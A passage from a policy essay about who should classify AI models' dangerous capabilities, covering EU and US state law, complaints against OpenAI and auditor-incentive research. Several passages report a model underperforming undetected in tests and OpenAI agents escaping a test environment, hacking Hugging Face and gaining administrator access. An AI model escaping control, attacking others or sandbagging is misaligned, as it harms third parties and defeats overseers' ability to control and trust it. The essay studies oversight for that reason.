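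Even the original form had no field for the date of the assessment or the version of the system assessed. This matters much more for software that its provider updates every month than for a tool that stays the same. A provider must keep its entry up to date, but a reader may not be able to tell whether the provider rechecked an unchanged entry or forgot about it.

Few entries are likely to appear soon, because the European Union moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 6. It makes sense to treat the duty to register under Article 49 as starting on the same date, since a provider can hardly register a conclusion under Article 6(3) before that article applies. Read literally, however, the Act started that duty in August 2026, because Article 49 is in Section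 5, which the delay does not cover.

Systems already on sale by then may never get an entry. Providers have to register a system before they put it on the market, and the amended Act applies to existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Existing systems that their providers consider harmless are probably exempt too, since it would be odd to demand more of them than of high-risk ones.

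### The separate route for the most capable models

Tern, unlike FormFit, would come under the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. The Act has a stricter category for such models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The 2026 amendments kept Articles 51 and 52, which govern this category.

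Under Article 51, a model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the model's parameters by the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. If Tern had 100 billion parameters and Larkfield trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the result would be 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

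Larkfield would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that Tern, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate a model that no one has notified it about, or one below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results, model size and number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

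This procedure puts the burden of proof on the developer. Once Tern crosses the compute threshold, Larkfield has to convince the Commission, whereas it can exempt FormFit by itself, and that decision stands until an authority finds reason to doubt it. A compute threshold also leaves much less room for judgement than a phrase like "meaningful help", although outsiders usually can't check how much compute a model used because developers rarely publish it.

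But compute is a poor guide to any particular danger. A small model trained mainly on biology could stay below 10²⁵ operations and still be more useful to someone building a weapon than a much larger general model. The Commission could designate it, but only after learning that it exists and what it can do.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list. The Commission had not published one when the duties began in August 2025, and it is unclear whether one has appeared since.

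Even a complete list would help the microbiologist only to a limited extent. It would include Tern because of its computing power or general capabilities and would not show whether Larkfield had placed it above or below its biological weapons threshold. It would also leave out negative decisions. If Larkfield persuaded the Commission that Tern posed no systemic risk, Tern would not be on the list, and Article 52 doesn't require anyone to publish the successful argument. The register of exempted systems, by contrast, exists to record negative classifications.

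### What the Code of Practice makes public

Providers must evaluate models with systemic risk, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The code's chapter on safety and security addresses dangerous capabilities more directly than anything in the register. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They write a framework with risk tiers, which they define mainly by what a model can do. For each model, they give the AI Office a report with the test results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable.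 If Larkfield signed, it would give the AI Office its reasoning about Tern, including the evidence on biology.

The public gets much less, because a signatory publishes only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. It doesn't have to publish a report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. Larkfield's summary of Tern's report would have to describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but could probably leave out the size of the trial and the dissenting biologist. The summaries also have no standard form, so readers would struggle to compare one developer's with another's.

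The code has limited legal force. The European Union noted in the 2026 amendments that following such a code creates no presumption of compliance with the Act, and it withdrew the Commission's power to make the code binding on everyone. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether codes of practice are adequate. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another way, but the Act, unlike some American state laws, does not require it to publish a safety framework.

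Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, test their models, fine them and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The Commission can therefore overrule Larkfield, but it is hard for a user to get its attention. The Act gives companies that build a model into their own products a specific right to complain about its provider, and the scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert. The microbiologist only uses Tern, so she would have to write to the AI Office without any right to a reply, or persuade one of the panel's experts to take up her case.

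## What do American state laws make public, and what happened when outsiders objected?

California and New York go further than the European Union in one respect by requiring the largest developers to publish the rules they use to classify their models, and then to follow those rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state sets a capability threshold or empowers an official to decide that a model has crossed one. But a small watchdog group has twice used OpenAI's own publications to argue that the company broke the Californian law.

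The two laws have much in common. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amended law copies California's wording on frameworks and release reports. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
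|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Statement of who owns the developer | Not required | Every two years |

### Which developers have to publish

Both laws cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Larkfield trained Tern with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but only about an eighth of the American one, so neither state law would make the company publish anything about the model.

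Suppose Larkfield trains a larger model, Tern 2, with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the same committee clears it on the same kind of evidence. How much the company must disclose depends on its revenue. Only "large" developers, which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to publish a framework or summarise their risk assessments. If Larkfield took in $400 million, its release report would need to give only the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A young company with rich investors could train a very capable model before its revenue reached the limit.

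A developer that considers itself below either limit doesn't have to file that conclusion anywhere. These laws have no equivalent of Europe's register of exempted systems.

### What the framework and the release report contain

A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company defines its thresholds, assesses models against them, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its models internally. The RAISE Act specifies which harms the thresholds should address, but not where the thresholds should lie. The harms are incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition excludes harm from information that people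 can find elsewhere in much the same form. Larkfield could use this exclusion to discount much of what Tern 2 can explain about microbiology, because the facts are in textbooks, but textbooks usually don't explain why a particular experiment failed.

The developer must review its framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. It could therefore change a threshold on the day it releases a model, and outsiders might spend a month comparing the model with the old threshold.

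By the day of release, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include these in a system card. In its findings, the New York State Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". But the act sets no standard form for these summaries, so readers will have as much trouble comparing developers as they do under the EU's code of practice.

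The microbiologist who doubted Tern's classification would learn more about Tern 2, because she would see the threshold and at least an outline of the results. But the summary could still leave out the size of the trial and the fact that a biologist dissented, as it could under the EU's code.

The redaction rules don't solve this problem. A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and an investigator can later ask for the full text. But if Larkfield never mentions the dissent in its summary, it hasn't redacted anything and doesn't have to explain the omission under these rules.

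The ban on misleading statements may be more useful to her. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Larkfield's committee sincerely believed that the model fell below the threshold, so a dispute would depend on whether it was reasonable to say so based on one small trial and a split panel. This is probably the closest either law comes to letting a court examine a negative classification. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its own framework because it misread it in good faith has still broken the law.

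### What only the state sees

The release report is due when a developer makes a model available to others. A large developer also sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally, normally every three months. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives these summaries and must restrict access to them, and they are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. California has a similar arrangement with its Office of Emergency Services. The public therefore can't use these laws to find out how a developer has classified a model for as long as the developer uses it only internally.

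Reports of serious incidents are confidential too. From 2028, New York's office will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about them. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only "may" review their reports, whereas it must review developers'. The microbiologist has no incident to report, though, because her complaint is that Larkfield misjudged what the model could do.

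New York also has something like a register. From 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and, for a privately held company, everyone who has owned 5% or more of it in the past five years. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected.

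The act's list of what this statement must contain does not include the developer's models or their classifications. Larkfield's statement would show who owns the company but not that Tern 2 exists. The state could change this without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements. New York may therefore be closer to a public register of classifications than its statute suggests, but officials would have to decide to build one.

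### Who can enforce the rules

In both California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and New York's RAISE Act creates no right for private persons to sue. A large developer in New York risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a misleading statement. It is unclear whether a penalty of a few million dollars would deter a company of this size.

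By the five conditions for a contestable decision, the laws do fairly well at making the decision and the rule behind it public, and less well at making the grounds public. They do little for objectors. Every release report must include a way to contact the developer, but the developer doesn't have to reply. Under either law, only the company can reclassify a model. If the attorney general won a case over Tern 2, Larkfield would pay a penalty, but the model would stay below the threshold until Larkfield's own committee reclassified it.

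SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Congress could override all of these laws. In November 2025 a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed a clause in the annual defence bill that would have displaced state laws on AI risks, as the California Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The Trump administration wants one federal law instead of a patchwork of state ones, and Wiley's lawyers see the RAISE Act as in tension with that aim. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that California had begun to answer. New York's office can let developers meet their duty to report incidents by following an equivalent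 federal standard, but this option doesn't cover the framework or the release report.

### February 2026: a rating without the matching safeguards

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the indicative thresholds on all three of the company's main tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

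The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, compared the rating with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework attaches special safeguards to a High rating in cybersecurity, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

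OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It pointed to a note in the system card, where it had called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said there that it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

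Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small policy organisation, read the documents and found no ambiguity. He is not neutral, since Encode worked on SB 53 and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private communications about the bill, which he took as an attempt to intimidate a critic. But OpenAI had conceded in its note that the wording could give readers the impression Calvin had formed. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, because outsiders can't hold a company to a rule if the company explains the rule's meaning only when applying it. OpenAI promised to be more explicit in future versions of the framework, but the April 2025 version is still current.

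OpenAI's defence moved the dispute from a High rating to the conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A negative classification like this is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI had no settled threshold for long-range autonomy, and it admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for it either.

The evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. But when the security company Irregular gave it a set of challenges that require planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, it solved none. A model can also improve at working alone without becoming good enough to need special safeguards. OpenAI could therefore reasonably doubt that the model had long-range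 autonomy, but it could hardly rule it out. When the company faced the same kind of doubt about cyber capability, it chose the stricter classification.

The card also suggests that OpenAI could not have met the stricter reading of its framework. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

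The Midas Project could make a detailed case because OpenAI had published the framework, the rating and its doubts about the tests. But the state disclosed much less. A representative of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that his office was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons for such a policy, but it meant that nobody outside the office could tell whether it was investigating the complaint, had rejected it or had never opened a file. Developers and critics therefore still did not know which reading of the framework was binding.

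### September 2026: the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. A developer can thus choose which of its promises become legally binding. If OpenAI now failed to follow the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general probably could not treat that alone as a breach of the duty to follow its official framework, though he might still argue that OpenAI had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

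OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out three risk tiers for each except manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since released three models without assigning any of them a tier. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists them as the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers.

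OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. All three models have classifications under the Preparedness Framework.

That answer is fairly good for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Tier 3 definition for cyberattacks matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. A missing tier label is therefore more inconvenient than dangerous here, because anyone who knows that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical can work out the tier.

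But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so readers have nothing to translate for this risk. To reach OpenAI's Tier 2, a model must, among other things, be able to reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to. That sounds close to Tier 2, although the tier also requires performance broadly equal to a human expert's on long, complex tasks. The public can see some of the evidence but not what OpenAI concluded from it. Loss of control was also an urgent concern that summer, because in July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company.

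The law seems to leave OpenAI few defences. If the company assessed the models for loss of control under its framework, it should have summarised the assessment and its results when it released the models. If it made no such assessment, it may not have followed the framework. Its best defence is probably the framework's wording. OpenAI promised to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. A court might accept that such a promise commits the company to very little.

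This complaint required less expertise than the one in February. The Midas Project only had to notice that something the framework had led readers to expect was missing, without interpreting an ambiguous sentence or judging how autonomous a model was. Omissions are easy to spot when a developer has said in advance what it will include, and a standard form would make them even easier to spot.

### What the attorney general did next

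Bonta's public steps that autumn concerned the attack in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law. In an interview reported by Cheng (2026) in *Rob Bonta*, Bonta called the matter a "top priority" and said his office was looking very closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

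California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

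The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and failing to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what the Midas Project had alleged under SB 53 about other conduct. The older laws also have a practical advantage, because the state is seeking an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change how it works, whereas the RAISE Act's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty.

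The complaint also suggests that requests for documents can reveal little. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding some of this information. But if the state's account is right, even an attorney general with subpoena power struggled to learn what had happened inside the company, and members of the public have only what the company publishes.

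### The debate on changing SB 53

California concluded that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The RAISE Act's definition, which closely follows California's, shows why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A two-day break-in that injured nobody can therefore fall outside both categories. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

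OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. It was the first major developer to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to apply before release, during a model's training and testing, and to require developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger security throughout development, so that models can't circumvent a developer's internal controls.

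The request addresses a real gap and would add to OpenAI's own duties, but it defines an incident narrowly. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access. Such an attack would not count under OpenAI's wording unless it put someone else's data at risk, even though it may reveal just as much about whether the developer can control its models. The request also covers what models do, not how developers classify them. If California had adopted it before the summer, the state might have heard about the Hugging Face attack sooner, but OpenAI would have had no new duty to publish a loss-of-control tier for Astra.

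In a report published in November, Ziosi and colleagues describe the logic of SB 53 as "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues consider the checking unfinished and say California will need more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. They also consider several basic choices still open, including which companies the law should cover and how to sort incoming incident reports. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but now work for organisations with a stake in it.

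Another open choice is how detailed a framework should be, and both complaints against OpenAI depended on detail. The Midas Project could object in February because the Preparedness Framework tied particular safeguards to a particular rating, and in September because the Frontier Governance Framework listed tiers that the system cards left out. If a company had promised only to "assess and manage serious risks responsibly," the group would have had nothing to compare. Unless the state sets a minimum level of detail, cautious lawyers will advise developers to promise less as long as developers choose their own wording and answer in court for breaking it.

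## Should the developer make the decision at all?

A developer should make the first classification of its model, because nobody else can do so during training, but that classification shouldn't be final. Most developers now set the threshold for a dangerous capability, judge whether a model has crossed it and decide how to respond. In spring 2025, for instance, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a later revision might reach the critical level. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had made all of these decisions. Different parties could make them instead. The best arguments for relying on developers concern judging the model, and give little reason to let them set the threshold too.

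### What developers can do better than outsiders

A developer can test a model while it is still in training, switch off its refusals, read its written reasoning and train it further to see what an attacker could get out of it. Outsiders usually can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, reported that evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, a model's internal workings or even basic documentation of its training. Many tested models through the public interface or had a short period of access before release.

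Developers do have this advantage, but partly because they decide who else gets access. A law could require them to give an evaluator much of the access their own staff have. As Brundage and colleagues point out, companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. Better access is a good reason for Larkfield to run the tests on its models, but a weaker reason for it to decide alone what the results mean.

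Developers also have more experts. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable models. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, had just over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But before some releases, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems that the developers had missed, and the developers then fixed them. Close-knit teams are also prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. That is a risk for a committee of five colleagues like Larkfield's.

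Speed is a stronger argument for letting the developer decide. Certifying an aircraft takes months, and a new AI model might be out of date by then. A developer may also need to classify a model several times during training and can't wait for an official each time. But outside evaluators currently usually get a few days to a few weeks, so they delay releases very little. A more thorough evaluation would take longer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong classification could do, which for biological weapons is a great deal.

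Outside evaluation also costs money, and if only careful companies pay for it, they will be at a disadvantage. But this is a better argument for requiring every large developer to pay than for exempting them all.

### Why the developer's judgement is suspect

A developer usually loses money by classifying its own model as dangerous. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to test less or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. Developers still sometimes choose the stricter class. OpenAI treated Astra as Critical, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections before establishing that the model needed them. These cases can't show how often commercial interest leads to a lenient classification, because a wrongly lenient decision is much less likely to come to light than a strict one.

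Experts take the conflict of interest seriously. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, second only to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The lowest-rated statement was that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), but the experts also tended to reject leaving this to governments alone (−0.42). They were more divided over who should check whether a system exceeds a threshold. The statement that outside auditors should do this, accredited or not, was among the five that divided them most. The survey did not measure how companies behave.

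The freedom to reword thresholds makes the conflict worse. If Larkfield finds that Tern 2 gives novices "significant help", it can add safeguards, or it can change the threshold to "decisive help". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework only 25% for outside validation of its risk models, which the company approves internally. Some rewording is necessary because tests go out of date and new dangers appear, and developers may be the first to notice. But a public body could control the wording and let Larkfield apply it. That would deal with the objection about rewording, though Larkfield would still have a commercial interest in the result.

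Competition would be a problem even if every developer were honest. When buyers can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. Giving the decision to a national regulator would only partly solve this, because the regulator may also worry about its country's companies falling behind.

Some of the support for outside supervision of AI developers has come from their own employees. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently, and several contributors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended using the industry's expertise but verifying its safety claims independently. This is more promising than taking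 the decision away from the developer altogether, provided that whoever verifies the claims can also change the decision.

### When it pays to classify a model too low

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it is rational for someone who has done something harmful to admit it. In their model, an authority examines a firm with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* if it finds a violation. A firm that reports itself pays a reduced penalty *r*, and the authority doesn't examine it. Silence costs the firm *ps* on average, so it reports if

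*r* ≤ *ps*

If the chance of an examination is 10% and the sanction is $1 million, a firm that stays silent pays $100,000 on average. The firm will then report itself if the reduced penalty is $100,000 or less. If the authority sets the reduced penalty at exactly $100,000, a violation costs the firm as much as before, so the law deters just as many violations. But the authority saves money because it no longer has to examine the firms that report themselves.

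A second version of the model is closer to classification because it has several acts of different severity, and people report which one they committed. They tell the truth if reporting a milder act would save them no more than the expected penalty for lying. Under the best scheme, the authority most often examines people who say they did nothing harmful, and never examines those who admit to the worst acts.

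For AI, this suggests that a regulator should spend most of its effort on negative classifications. To do so, it needs to know which ones exist, and a register would list them. The regulator would still need to check whether developers that choose the stricter class have put the safeguards in place.

Kaplow and Shavell didn't write about AI, and the following adaptation of their model is new here, not theirs. Classifying a model too low pays when

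*C* > *d* × *f* × (*F* + *R*)

*C* is what the stricter class would cost the developer, *d* is the chance that someone detects the misclassification, and *f* is the chance of then proving the developer at fault. *F* is the fine and *R* is the loss from a damaged reputation.

Suppose Larkfield has grown enough for California's law to apply in full, and its committee privately believes that Tern 2 is above the biological weapons threshold. Admitting this would mean a month's delay and new safeguards, which together would cost $40 million. The fine would be $1 million, California's maximum for one violation. The other figures are invented.

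| | Without a register | With a register |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the stricter class (*C*) | $40 million | $40 million |
| Chance of detection (*d*) | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of proving fault (*f*) | 50% | 75% |
| Fine (*F*) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Reputational loss (*R*) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss from classifying too low | $2.55 million | $15.3 million |

The register makes the expected loss six times as large, but Larkfield still gains by classifying the model too low. The fine hardly matters because, even if Larkfield were certain to pay it, it would be a fortieth of what the company saves.

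Registration raises the chance of detection because a rival or the microbiologist can compare the entry with what the model does. It raises the chance of proving fault because Larkfield has to state its rule and the grounds for it on a particular date, and can't come up with better grounds later. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would still protect Larkfield in many cases. Registration may also increase the reputational loss, since a false public statement looks worse than silence. If that loss rose to $150 million, the expected total would be $45.3 million and honesty would be cheaper, but nobody knows how much customers would care.

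Registration doesn't change the fine or the cost of the stricter class, but a legislature could raise the fine. With the other figures in the table unchanged, the fine without a register would have to exceed $750 million to make honest classification cheaper than misclassification. With a register, it would have to exceed only about $83 million. A developer can reduce the cost of the stricter class by building the safeguards before it needs them.

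The calculation leaves out compensation for victims, which could be enormous after a catastrophe, although a company can't pay more than it has. It also assumes that a company's reputation suffers only if fault is proven, when a plausible accusation may be enough.

More seriously, the formula applies only to a developer that knows the right answer. Kaplow and Shavell note that a firm may fail to report a toxic chemical because it doesn't know that the law covers it. Similarly, a developer that has tested too little may sincerely believe that its model is safe. Larger penalties for lying won't change that belief, but the developer might test more if it had to publish its grounds for judging the model safe, or if the law also punished careless testing.

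### A regulator or a presumption instead

A regulator could classify every model itself. It doesn't profit from a release, and the law can give it the power to demand access. Anderljung and colleagues considered going further and requiring a licence to deploy, or even to develop, the most capable models. They also warned that regulation could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with AI.

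The main difficulty with having a public body decide instead is capacity. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) examines the resources, competence and access that such a body would need, and few governments have enough of all three. A regulator that had to classify every new model and significant update would probably end up relying on the developer's own tests. It would do better to examine a smaller number of doubtful cases thoroughly, with the power to overturn the developer's decision.

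A presumption would help it choose those cases. The law would treat a model as dangerous once it met a simple condition, and the developer would have to apply the safeguards unless it could show they were unnecessary. The developer would have a reason to produce good evidence, because weak tests would leave the model in the stricter class. At present, a weak test can help a developer classify its model as not dangerous.

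The condition is hard to choose. The EU presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls such limits a proxy. In the public consultation alongside Schuett and colleagues' survey, 25 of the 45 participants called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 thought compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold. Brundage and colleagues add that counting only initial training operations has become less informative, because developers now gain more from later reinforcement learning and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

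A better presumption for biological weapons might start from test results. For instance, a model could be presumed to be above the threshold if it matched the biology scores of any model its developer had already placed there. Developers might then train models to do badly on those tests, so the regulator would have to change the tests regularly and keep some secret. Someone would also have to judge the developer's rebuttal. A presumption therefore still needs a regulator, but it can reduce the regulator's workload and decide cases where the evidence is unclear.

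### Would an outside evaluator be independent?

Another possibility is to let an outside evaluator classify the model. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to obtain independent evaluations when they can find qualified evaluators. But as long as Larkfield can choose its evaluator, pay it and refuse to work with it again, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this incentive can matter.

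Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The rules required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify those who cheated. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than the cost of proper measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

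Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. Over two years they studied 473 plants, about half of which they randomly placed under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
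- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some of the plants still under the old system, to see how honest the auditors' reports were. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for particulates, such as soot and dust, above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

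The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Mongabay India (2025) reports that Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* also links the experiment to India's newer national rules, which may allow random allocation of auditors.

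This is strong evidence that outside auditors can be badly biased when the companies they audit hire them, and that different incentives can make them much more honest. It doesn't show which part of the package mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts except the accuracy bonus together. Some false reporting continued.

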